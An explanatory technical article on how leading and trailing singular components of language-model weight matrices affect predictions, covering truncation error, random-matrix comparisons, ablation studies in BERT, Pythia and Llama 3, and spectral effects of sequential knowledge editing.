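# Leading and trailing singular components of language model weight matrices: which ones drive predictions and which can be removed

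## What leading and trailing components of a weight matrix are

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Compression researchers use it to shrink models by keeping the large pieces and discarding the rest. Others use it to look for traces of what a model has learned, or to decide where they can change the weights with the least harm. All of them need to know what the small pieces contribute, but experiments have given conflicting results.

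Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of d numbers called its hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In the attention part, a query matrix and a key matrix turn the hidden states into vectors whose inner products determine how strongly each token draws on the others. A value matrix computes what the tokens pass on, and an attention-output matrix maps the result back to the hidden state. In the MLP, an up-projection matrix widens the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and a down-projection matrix brings the vector back to width d. *A Comprehensive Survey of Compression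 Algorithms for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives 4d as the conventional size of the widened vector. Many models add a gate-projection matrix, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection entry by entry. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Each of these matrices W takes an input vector x and returns Wx.

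### The decomposition

For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the SVD is

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0,

where the sum has as many terms as the smaller of m and n. Each vᵢ is an input direction, a vector of length one in the space of inputs. Each uᵢ is an output direction, also of length one, and the number σᵢ is the singular value. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Multiplying by x gives

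Wx = Σ σᵢ (vᵢᵀx) uᵢ.

The factor vᵢᵀx measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ. The term multiplies that amount by the singular value and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each term as a separate input-output mapping. Because the directions are perpendicular, the mappings do not interfere inside the matrix, although later layers mix their outputs.

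The leading components are the terms with the largest singular values, and the trailing components are those with the smallest. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) calls the trailing components "higher-order" and the leading ones "lower-order", names that are easy to misread. Truncating W to rank k means replacing it with Wₖ, the sum of its first k terms.

### From the weights to the outputs

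The usual justification for truncation is the Eckart–Young theorem (also called Eckart–Young–Mirsky), which states that Wₖ is the closest matrix to W among all matrices M of rank k or less. Distance here is the Frobenius norm of W − M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared distance between W and Wₖ is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, Σ_{i>k} σᵢ². Wₖ is also optimal in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which W − M can amplify an input. Sharma and colleagues use this version of the theorem, in which the distance between W and Wₖ is σₖ₊₁.

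Both versions compare one table of numbers with another. Neither involves an input, and a model's behaviour depends on what the matrix does to the inputs that actually reach it. The error that truncation causes on a single input is

Wx − Wₖx = Σ_{i>k} σᵢ (vᵢᵀx) uᵢ.

Since the uᵢ are perpendicular and of length one, the squared length of this error is Σ_{i>k} σᵢ² (vᵢᵀx)², with no cross terms. Averaging over inputs turns (vᵢᵀx)² into vᵢᵀCvᵢ, where C = E[xxᵀ] is the matrix of average products between input coordinates. The expected squared output error is therefore

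E‖Wx − Wₖx‖² = Σ_{i>k} σᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ.

*Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) gives the output error for any replacement matrix W′ as tr((W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ), with C summed over tokens instead of averaged. Substituting Wₖ for W′ yields the sum above. A component's contribution to the error is thus the product of how much the matrix amplifies its input direction and how much of the input lies in that direction. If inputs were equally strong in every direction, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the output error would be proportional to the weight error in the Eckart–Young theorem. The ranking by singular value carries over to the outputs without further assumptions only in that case.

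A component's share of a matrix's norm can be very different from its share of the output. Let W = diag(10, 1, 0.1), the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The numbers are also its singular values, and its input and output directions are the coordinate axes. Let x = (0.01, 0.1, 20). Then Wx = (0.1, 0.1, 2), which has length 2.005. Truncating W to rank 2 deletes the 0.1, which is about 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm of 10.05. This removes the output's third entry, whose length of 2 is over 99% of the original length. The remaining vector, (0.1, 0.1, 0), has length 0.14. (Lengths of perpendicular pieces combine by their squares, so 2 and 0.14 give 2.005.) Deleting the largest component instead would remove a piece with 99.5% of the matrix's norm, but the piece removed from the output would have length 0.1, or 5% of the original.

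In trained models, removing smaller singular components sometimes does more damage than removing larger ones. Zhou, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, deleted groups of singular components from attention matrices in the last layers of Llama-3-8B, group by group in order of size, and measured how well the model then predicted Wikipedia text. The damage did not fall steadily from the largest group to the smallest. They conjecture that this is because weight error and output error differ when inputs favour some directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, likewise attribute the heavy accuracy losses of plain SVD to the high variance of real inputs. An earlier method rescales each input coordinate by its average size, but this does not fully solve the problem. In *SVD-LLM*'s illustration of that method, removing a singular value of 0.1 causes an output error of 1.1, while removing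 one of 0.9 causes an error of only 0.7.

Wang and colleagues therefore decompose WS instead of W, where S is a matrix satisfying SSᵀ = C. They truncate the SVD of WS and multiply the result by S⁻¹. In these "whitened" coordinates, the output error from dropping one component equals its singular value, and Abbasi and colleagues prove that truncation there gives the smallest output error possible at a given rank. Suppose, in the example, that the three input coordinates vary independently around zero with typical sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 20. Then S = diag(0.01, 0.1, 20) and WS = diag(0.1, 0.1, 2), so the trailing component of W has become the leading component of WS. A result about the components of a whitened matrix is therefore not direct evidence about the components of W. "Leading" and "trailing" refer to the components of W unless otherwise stated.

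C also depends on the text used to estimate it. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out that compression methods usually estimate C once, on a fixed calibration set, and then apply the same truncation to every later input. A direction that contributes almost nothing on encyclopedia articles may contribute much more on computer code or arithmetic, and a C estimated only from encyclopedia articles would not show this.

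### From the outputs to the loss

A small output error at one matrix still does not settle what happens to the model's predictions. Later layers can amplify or damp the error, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that the shifts can compound when many matrices are truncated. The quantity of interest is the change in the loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next. Park and colleagues give the standard estimate for a small change δw to the weights:

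δL ≈ gᵀδw + ½ δwᵀHδw,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H its matrix of second derivatives. If training has brought the model to a minimum, g is near zero and the second term cannot be negative, so a small cut can only leave the loss where it was or raise it.

Abbasi and colleagues keep the first term instead and measure the gradient on a small calibration set. They estimate the loss change from removing each component of the whitened matrix as −σᵢ uᵢᵀGvᵢ, where G is the gradient in the whitened coordinates. This estimate can have either sign, and it is negative for some components, meaning that removing them is expected to lower the loss. The two estimates are compatible because a model at a minimum of the loss on its training text may not be at a minimum for other text, and is even less likely to be at one for a particular task. Truncating a single matrix could therefore raise accuracy,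 as Sharma and colleagues claim.

Researchers knew long before language models that a parameter's size does not always match its importance. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites the 1990 "optimal brain damage" work of LeCun and colleagues, who found that deleting the parameters whose removal raised training error the least did less harm to a network than deleting those with the smallest magnitude.

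### Principal components of the activations

Some papers call the leading components of a weight matrix "principal", a word that usually refers to principal component analysis. That method takes a layer's activations, the vectors that flow through the model as it processes text, and finds the directions along which they vary most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, whereas the vᵢ can be computed from the weight matrix alone, without running the model. In the diagonal example, the inputs vary most along the third axis, which is the input direction of the trailing component.

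In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) measure how closely the input directions of a weight matrix align with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance matrix. For each input direction, they take the eigenvector with which it has the largest inner product. They find no overlap at random initialisation, so any alignment in a trained model comes from training. They also cite Yu and Wu's finding that the features inside transformers often have low rank while the weight matrices do not. Low-dimensional activations therefore don't show that only a few components of a weight matrix matter.

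Papers define the covariance slightly differently. Staats and colleagues subtract the mean activation first. Zhou and colleagues do not, and note that their "covariance" departs from the formal definition. The C in the error formula is computed without subtracting the mean, because a constant part of the input also contributes to the output, and truncation can remove that contribution. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) truncates a layer's outputs instead of its weights. It applies the SVD to a batch of output activations, which gives the closest low-rank version of that batch, and reports less damage than from truncating the weights.

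### Counting components

"The top 5%" of a spectrum has at least three meanings. Sharma and colleagues count components, keeping a chosen fraction of the maximum rank. Zhang and colleagues add up the singular values and take the smallest leading set that reaches 5% of the sum, which they call 5% of the "energy". Zhou and colleagues add up the squared singular values, as the Frobenius norm does, and other papers call that sum the "energy". Suppose a matrix has 4,096 singular values that fall in a straight line from the largest to zero. The three conventions then select roughly the following numbers of components.

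| Convention | Top 5% | Bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 205 | 205 |
| Sum of singular values | 104 | 916 |
| Sum of squares | 69 | 1,509 |

The differences are larger when the singular values fall off faster. In diag(10, 1, 0.1), the first component is one of three, but it accounts for 90% of the sum of the singular values and 99% of the sum of their squares. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. It is 1.01 for this matrix and would be 3 if the three values were equal. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) uses the stable rank to gauge how hard a matrix is to compress.

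Compression papers count stored numbers instead. Keeping k components of an m × n matrix as two thin factors takes k(m + n) numbers rather than mn. For a square matrix, this saves space only when more than half the components are discarded, and a 20% saving requires discarding 60% of them. The meaning of "compression ratio" also varies: Wang and colleagues use it for the share of parameters removed, while Xu uses it for the share kept.

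### Perplexity and accuracy

Several disagreements about trailing components arise because experimenters measured different things after removing them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss on a text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5. Task accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. In a multiple-choice test, accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest score, whereas perplexity depends on the probability the model gives each correct token.

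*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity mixes correctness with confidence. In the paper's simplest setting, a model makes yes-or-no predictions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability. By the paper's formula, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of about 2.0, because perplexity heavily penalises its rare but confident errors. A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65, so selecting by perplexity would favour the less accurate model. In a real model, Sharma and colleagues found that a truncation that improved answers to factual questions also worsened perplexity on the model's training data from 4.8 to 5.0.

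Perplexity tracks accuracy more closely on some tasks than on others. Across models compressed by SVD methods, Xu found a correlation between the two of 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared other kinds of compression on financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the compressed models correctly for classification but not for questions with numerical answers. Compression with Wanda, which sets individual weights to zero, preserved much more classification ability than numerical ability, a difference that a single perplexity value could not have shown.

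Accuracy cannot fall much below the level of guessing, so near that level it is a poor measure of how badly a model is damaged. When Wang and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B by 20% with two older methods, both models were ruined. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 1,727 with one method and 20,061 with the other, but average accuracy on seven tests was nearly the same, at 0.32 and 0.31.

Experiments have to determine whether the leading components drive a model's predictions and whether the trailing components are noise. The leading components drive predictions if the model keeps its abilities with those components alone and loses its abilities when they are disturbed. The trailing components are noise in the statistical sense if their singular values are distributed like those of a random matrix, as described by the Marchenko–Pastur law. They are noise in the practical sense if the model predicts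 no worse without them. A component can be noise in either sense without being noise in the other.

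## Trained spectra compared with random matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama

Training usually starts from weight matrices filled with independent random numbers. Such a matrix has large and small singular values even though it contains nothing learned, so Staats and colleagues use it as a null hypothesis. They regard components of a trained matrix as random if their singular values follow the distribution expected of a random matrix, and they take departures from that distribution as evidence of learning. They applied this test to BERT, a small language model from 2018 that fills in missing words; Pythia, a family of models released with checkpoints from throughout training; and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The largest singular values departed from the random distribution, as earlier work had led them to expect, and so did some of the smallest.

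### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (Without an index, σ here is the spread of the entries and not a singular value.) Let n be the longer side of the matrix and m the shorter side. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law places its singular values between two edges:

σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

A rough argument shows where the edges come from. If the matrix has n rows and m columns and is multiplied by a fixed vector of length one, each of the n output entries is a random number with standard deviation σ, so the output has a length of about σ√n. The SVD's input directions, however, depend on the matrix. The first is the direction the matrix stretches most, and the last is the one it stretches least. With m dimensions to choose from, these extremes lie about σ√m above and below the typical length,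 which puts the edges at σ(√n ± √m). A wide matrix has the same singular values as its transpose, so the argument covers both shapes.

The law also gives the density between the edges. With s for the singular value in units of σ√n, and s₋ and s₊ for the edges in the same units, it is

p(s) = n/(πms) · √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)).

Query matrices are often square, in which case √(m/n) is 1, the edges are 0 and 2, and the density is a quarter circle that is highest at zero. An MLP matrix that widens the hidden state fourfold has √(m/n) = 0.5 and edges at 0.5 and 1.5. The largest singular value of a random matrix of this shape is three times the smallest, while the smallest singular value of a square one is almost zero. The formula gives these values for the two shapes.

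| Random matrix, in units of σ√n | Square | 1:4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower edge | 0 | 0.5 |
| Upper edge | 2 | 1.5 |
| Largest value in the bottom tenth | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Bottom tenth's share of the squared singular values | 0.08% | 3.3% |
| Top tenth's share of the squared singular values | 31% | 19% |

Deleting "the smallest 10%" is therefore a much larger change to an MLP matrix than to a square attention matrix, even before any training.

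### Outliers below the lower edge

A singular value well outside the edges is an outlier. Training can create one above the upper edge in a matrix of any shape by strengthening a component. A square matrix cannot have one below the lower edge, because that edge is at zero and singular values cannot be negative. Its trailing components start near zero and can stay there or grow. In a 1:4 matrix, every component starts with a singular value of at least 0.5, so a component that training weakens to 0.2 becomes an outlier below the lower edge.

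Staats and colleagues explain that an unusually small singular value in a non-square matrix can be a result of learning, because lowering one singular value changes the weight of its direction relative to the others. They found such small outliers in the up- and down-projections. The absence of small outliers in a square matrix is much less informative, because the test could not have detected any.

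Identifying outliers also requires an estimate of σ, and researchers fit the random part of a trained spectrum in several ways. The choice can matter at the lower edge. Suppose the learned components of a 1:4 matrix hold a fifth of its total squared norm and the rest is random. Calculating σ from all the entries would overestimate the spread of the random part by about 12%. This would move the lower edge from 0.5 to 0.56, and about 3% of the random components would look like outliers. A convincing case for learned structure among the smallest singular values also needs evidence that does not depend on σ.

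### Random-looking components and useful ones

Researchers compared neural network weights with random matrices well before large language models. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) studied image networks such as AlexNet and Inception. In smaller and older networks, they found a singular value size that separates signal from noise, so one could in principle discard all smaller components. The best networks of that time instead had heavy-tailed spectra, with many more very large singular values than the Marchenko–Pastur law allows. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) lists similar tails in gradients, activations and data covariances as well as in weights.

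Removing small singular values does remove noise in some networks. *Boundary Between Noise and Information Applied to Filtering Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Staats, 2024) locates the boundary by testing whether the entries of the singular vectors are distributed like those of a random vector. Its filter deletes small singular values and shrinks large ones, because noise inflates them. The filter significantly improved generalisation in networks trained on data with some wrong labels. A language model trained on ordinary text may benefit less, since those networks had errors to memorise.

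Components that fit the random distribution may still contain something learned. Suppose training adds one fixed rank-one component to a random matrix. It produces an outlier only if its size exceeds (m/n)^(1/4) in units of σ√n, a standard result in random matrix theory. The threshold is 1 for a square matrix and about 0.71 for a 1:4 matrix. A weaker component leaves all the singular values within the random range. Agreement with the Marchenko–Pastur law is therefore weaker evidence that a component is noise than an outlier is that the matrix has learned structure.

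A network can also depend on components that really are random. Staats and colleagues tested this on networks that sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes. They trained one network normally and another in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. For lazy training, they multiplied the network's final scores by 15 and rescaled the loss, so that tiny weight changes had large effects on the output. The normal network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. They then removed singular values from the three layers that had 512 of them. Removing the smallest 20% made almost no difference to the normal network, but the lazy network lost a significant share of its accuracy. The lazy network remained more fragile until about 90% of the singular values had been removed, when both networks performed at chance.

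In a second experiment, they froze the first two layers of a network at their random initial values and trained only the later ones. This network reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for a fully trained one of the same shape. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the sum from the first two layers of both networks. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the random layers' output, in which information was spread over many components. In the fully trained network, a few strong components apparently carried most of what the later layers needed.

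These results come from small image classifiers, and the lazy regime is an artificial extreme. They still show that components that count as noise statistically can be essential in practice, so the experiments on language models had to examine more than the shape of the spectrum.

### Overlap with the activation covariance

As a second kind of evidence, Staats and colleagues measure the overlap between each input direction and its best-matching eigenvector of the activation covariance. This measure does not involve σ or the position of an edge.

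Some overlap arises by chance, because the measure is the largest of many inner products. In BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.04, but the largest of 768 such products is about √(2 ln 768 / 768), or 0.13. The best match among all 768 input directions of a random matrix would be about 0.18. The chance level for a single input direction falls as the dimension grows, to about 0.06 in Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Staats and colleagues report values above 0.5. At 0.5, a single eigenvector accounts for a quarter of the squared length of the input direction, compared with less than 2% at 0.13.

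The high overlaps occur mostly where the singular values depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law, at the top of the spectrum and, in some matrices, at the bottom. This is the most direct evidence on why leading components matter, and it suggests that training enlarges the singular values for directions along which the data vary.

The way training changes a matrix makes it plausible that ranking by singular value puts the right components first. For a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a sum of terms δxᵀ, one for each input, where δ is the gradient with respect to y. Its effect on an input direction v is the sum of δ(xᵀv). If xᵀv is small for all inputs, this sum is small too, and training leaves Wv almost unchanged. Along directions where the inputs vary strongly, the updates can be large. A component that grows in this way has a large singular value and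 also receives a lot of input, so both factors in its output error σᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ are large.

Training can also weaken a direction in which the inputs vary strongly. The component then has a small singular value but can still contribute more to the output than larger ones, as the smallest component of diag(10, 1, 0.1) did in the earlier example. In the final version of their paper (NeurIPS 2025), Staats and colleagues propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how small components can carry more information than larger ones.

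The overlap measure finds the best-matching eigenvector of the covariance matrix regardless of how much the data vary along it, and every covariance matrix has eigenvectors along which the data hardly vary. A high overlap therefore shows that the weights and the data share a direction, but not that much of the input lies along it or that later layers use it.

#### How the overlap develops in Pythia

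Across the Pythia checkpoints, the overlap at the small end of layer 10's down-projection appears only late in training, when the up-projection's overlap also increases drastically. Staats and colleagues suggest that the model learns more sophisticated concepts at that stage and stores some of them in the smallest components. The timing is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, because the overlap doesn't measure what a component represents.

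This overlap also varies by layer. In layer 15 of Pythia, the small components of the down-projection matrix have no such overlap, while the largest components of the attention-output matrix have some. The researchers note that this pattern resembles layer 10 at earlier checkpoints. This may mean that the layers adapt at different speeds. In Llama, small components align with the activations in more types of matrix. In layer 5, they do so in every type except the attention-output matrix, and in layer 15 the value matrix also has reduced overlap.

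Llama's query matrix is square, so it cannot have an outlier below the lower edge. In layer 5, however, the input directions with the smallest singular values align with the data, which a search for low outliers alone would miss. The attention-output matrix stays closest to its random starting state in all three models, which Staats and colleagues interpret as a sign that it learns few features.

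### Removing one tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues removed parts of the spectra of Pythia's weight matrices to find out which components the model uses. They ordered each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equally sized groups. For one type of matrix at a time, such as the query matrices, they set one group to zero in every layer at once. They then rebuilt the matrices with the original singular vectors and, without further training, measured how much perplexity rose on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

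Removing the top tenth of singular values caused substantial damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did less damage, as ranking them by size would predict. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect. Their spectrum looks close to random and removing parts of it does little damage, so the two senses of noise largely agree for these matrices.

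The up- and down-projections, which are the matrices with outliers below the lower edge, behaved differently. Removing their bottom tenth of singular values did more damage than removing any of several tenths in the middle, although the top remained the most important part.

Shape alone could explain part of the contrast with the attention matrices. In a random 1:4 matrix, the bottom tenth holds about 40 times as large a share of the squared singular values as in a random square matrix, so removing it should do more harm. But shape cannot explain why, within a single MLP matrix, removing the bottom tenth does more harm than removing a middle tenth. Every middle tenth has larger singular values by definition, so deleting it changes the weights more. The bottom tenth must therefore receive more input, or later layers must depend on it more. The overlap with the activations makes the first explanation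 likely, although the experiment did not separate the two.

Setting the bottom tenth of the singular values to zero truncates a matrix to 90% of its rank. In Pythia's MLP matrices, this removes a more useful tenth than a cut in the middle would. A compression method could instead keep both ends of the spectrum and drop the middle, using the same amount of storage. The single-tenth results don't show how well this would work for larger cuts, because truncating to half the rank removes five tenths at once, and their combined damage need not equal the sum of the separate ones. Each cut was also applied to all layers of the model, so a particular layer might still lose its bottom tenth without harm.

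### Before and after fine-tuning

The Pythia result seems to conflict with the gains that Sharma and colleagues obtained from LASER. Staats and colleagues proposed fine-tuning as the explanation and tested it with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. In one arm, they removed a tenth of the singular values from all matrices except the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and then fine-tuned the model. In the other, they fine-tuned first and removed the same tenth afterwards.

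Removing the top tenth lowered accuracy significantly whether it was done before or after fine-tuning, and doing it after left accuracy close to chance. Removing the bottom tenth before fine-tuning kept final accuracy within the error bars of five runs with different random seeds, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply.

The paper's February 2025 version concluded that small singular values "become important only after fine-tuning". This would reconcile two earlier results. Hsu and colleagues (2022), who developed the compression method Fisher-weighted SVD, fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found the small singular values critical. Sharma and colleagues truncated models without additional fine-tuning and found that performance improved.

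The removals in Pythia contradict the word "only", because the model had not been fine-tuned, yet the bottom tenth of singular values in its up- and down-projections mattered more than some tenths with larger values. Staats and colleagues use more cautious wording later, in the summary that accompanies their May 2025 code archive. They write that the smallest tenth can be the third most important during fine-tuning, and they present its role in pretrained models as a separate finding.

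The BERT experiment also confounds the timing of the removal with the chance to recover from it, because only a model that loses components before fine-tuning can adapt its remaining weights to the loss. The bottom tenth might therefore have been useful in the pretrained model too, but easy to replace. Staats and colleagues could have tested this with a third arm, in which they trained the fine-tuned model a little more after the removal. A quick recovery in accuracy would have suggested that the sharp drop came more from the lack of further training than from special information in the small components. Later studies have compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, which shows more directly where training changes them.

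BERT is also a small, old model, and BoolQ is only one task. A one-person follow-up project, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on several tasks from the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. Small singular values were essential for the more complex tasks early in fine-tuning but mattered less as training continued. The important ones were mainly in the early feed-forward layers. These results support the idea that fine-tuning can make trailing components important, but they also suggest that the size of the effect depends on the task and on when fine-tuning stops. A single BoolQ experiment therefore cannot establish a general rule.

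Differences other than fine-tuning could explain why the LASER and Pythia results conflict. Sharma and colleagues truncated one or a few matrices, chosen on validation data, and counted correct answers. Staats and colleagues truncated every matrix of a type and measured perplexity. Truncation can increase the number of correct answers while worsening perplexity, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' own test.

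Staats and colleagues suggest that alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, may also rely on the small components. If so, pruning an aligned model could accidentally erase its alignment. They add that alignment can hurt performance on reasoning tasks, so losing it might be one reason why truncation sometimes improves scores. This is a conjecture, because the experiment behind it measured how well BERT answers reading questions, and BERT has no alignment training. A direct test would remove the bottom tenth of the components from a chat model and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Loss of alignment also can't explain the gains that Sharma and colleagues found when they applied LASER to GPT-J, a pretrained model with no alignment training.

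## Rebuilding and disturbing Llama 3 one part of the spectrum at a time

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from only their leading components. In a separate test, they kept every component and added random changes to a chosen part of the spectrum. They were studying knowledge editing, which rewrites some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. They wanted to explain why thousands of edits in a row can ruin a model, even though single edits usually work.

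### Rebuilding from the leading components

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt each weight matrix from its largest components, keeping enough of them for their singular values to add up to a chosen share of the total. They tested the rebuilt model on four GLUE tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the top 5% of the total, the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance. Each MLP matrix in this model has 4,096 singular values. In a random matrix of the same shape, about 130 of them would make up the top 5%, and a trained matrix with larger leading values needs fewer.

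The top 5% of components clearly do a lot, but 62.6% is hard to interpret because most of these tasks offer two answers. If the original model scored 80% on such a task, random guessing would keep 62.5% of that score. Models that collapsed later in the study scored near zero on GLUE, presumably because they no longer gave usable answers. The rebuilt model had therefore kept some ability, though it may have been little more than the ability to answer in the right form. The experiment also has no matching rebuild from middle or trailing components, and GLUE hardly tests factual recall or arithmetic. The missing 37% must depend on components outside the top 5%, but the result doesn't show which ones.

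### Random changes of equal size

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues divided the spectrum into ten groups, each holding a tenth of the sum of the singular values. For a group G, they generated the random matrix

Δ = Σ_{j∈G} Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where each αᵢⱼ is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The matrix sends every input direction in the group to a random mixture of output directions and ignores input along all the others. They then scaled Δ to a fixed Frobenius norm ε and added it to W.

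In deletion experiments, the damage could reflect either the size of the change or its location in the spectrum. Here, all changes have the same norm, so only the location differs. Changes to the leading groups, which cover the first 20% of the sum, sharply degraded GLUE performance. Changes to the last 30% had minor or negligible effects.

The groups contain different numbers of directions. In a random matrix of this shape, the first group would have about 270 and the last about 670, and large leading values make the difference greater. A leading direction therefore receives a larger share of the change than a trailing one. This matters less than it seems, because a smaller group also picks up input from fewer directions. Averaged over the random coefficients, the squared length of the output error on an input x is

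ε² · (1/|G|) · Σ_{j∈G} (vⱼᵀx)²,

where |G| is the number of directions in the group. This is ε² times the average squared input along the group's directions. The singular values do not appear in it. Since the errors point in random output directions whichever group is disturbed, the most likely reason for the greater damage at the top is that Llama's inputs are stronger along the leading input directions. That agrees with the overlap between leading directions and activations that Staats and colleagues measured.

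Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on the output side, where Δ sends all the input directions to random combinations of one group's output directions. The expected length of the error is the same for every group, because each group receives the same input. Disturbing the leading output directions still did much more damage. Input strength cannot explain this, so later layers must respond more strongly to errors along those directions.

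A direction that receives strong input, and whose output later layers use heavily, should be both important to general abilities and fragile, because errors in its weights have large effects. The researchers nonetheless call it paradoxical that the directions most associated with general abilities are also the most fragile.

### What factual edits do to the leading directions

Many editing methods treat the down-projection matrix as a lookup table. A vector k, called the key, enters the matrix when the model reads about a subject and a relation, such as the Eiffel Tower and its location. The output, called the value, encodes the answer. To install new answers, the editor stacks the keys as columns of a matrix K and the desired values as columns of V, and looks for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)K ≈ V. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*,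 give the least-squares solution:

Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

K₀ contains keys from ordinary text, so K₀K₀ᵀ is the matrix C from the truncation error, up to a constant factor. Its inverse shrinks changes in directions where ordinary inputs are strong. The rank of Δ is at most the number of facts in the batch.

Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, in 20 rounds of 100, with MEMIT, an editor that spreads changes over several neighbouring layers. The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of false statements that tests whether a model adopts a new answer. Performance on both the edited facts and GLUE was stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and collapsed almost completely by round 20.

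Over the same rounds, the researchers tracked the components that made up the top 10% of the sum. The leading singular vectors of the edited matrix gradually rotated away from those of the original and were nearly perpendicular to them by round 20. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the low-rank matrices built from the leading components before and after editing, which stayed near its initial value in the early rounds and fell sharply after about round 15. With AlphaEdit, a more stable editor, both the rotation and the collapse came later. GLUE performance collapsed after about 8,000 edits, and by 10,000 the highest similarity between a leading vector and any original one was below 0.3.

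Rotation and collapse clearly occur together, but the timing does not show that rotation causes collapse. With MEMIT, abilities were already deteriorating at round 10, several rounds before the sharp fall in low-rank similarity. Smaller distortions might have been enough to cause this deterioration, or something else might have caused both changes.

One possible explanation is the growth of the weights. In a layer of GPT-J that Zhang and colleagues also edited with MEMIT, the norm rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits. Those edits can add at most 2,000 components, so even if the added norm were spread evenly over them, each would be larger than the norm of the entire original matrix. The top singular vectors of the edited matrix therefore reflect the edits, which have displaced the original components from the top of the ranking without necessarily changing their direction. *Tracing and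 Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this displacement to undo edits made with ROME, which changes one fact at a time. It hypothesises that the top components of an edited matrix resemble the ROME update, and it removes top components to reverse the edit.

Displacement alone need not harm the model. After editing, an input along an original leading direction vⱼ produces σⱼuⱼ + Δvⱼ, which is the original output σⱼuⱼ plus a term Δvⱼ from the edits. If that term is large, it corrupts the signal that later layers receive.

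### Keeping edits out of the leading directions

REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, removes this addition. It takes the update from any editor and writes it in terms of the matrix's own singular vectors, as ΔW = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ with αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ. It then finds the smallest k for which the first k singular values reach a share τ of the sum, usually 10%, and keeps only

ΔW_safe = Σ_{i>k} Σ_{j>k} αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.

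ΔW_safe leaves out every term with a leading input or output direction. It even leaves out terms that carry trailing input into a leading output direction, because they would mix new signals into an output that later layers depend on. For each protected direction vⱼ, we have ΔW_safe vⱼ = 0, so the edited matrix still sends vⱼ to exactly σⱼuⱼ.

The researchers confirm that under REVIVE the leading vectors keep a similarity of 1 with the originals throughout editing. The algebra guarantees this as long as no edit grows large enough to displace them, so the result checks the method but doesn't test the explanation for collapse. A better test is whether the model keeps working. After 10,000 edits, models with REVIVE retained an average of 86.34% of their GLUE performance, whereas the performance of models edited with MEMIT alone had fallen to near zero after 3,000.

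The edits also succeeded. The table shows Llama 3's results as percentages. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and the longest run on it had 19,086 edits instead of 20,000.

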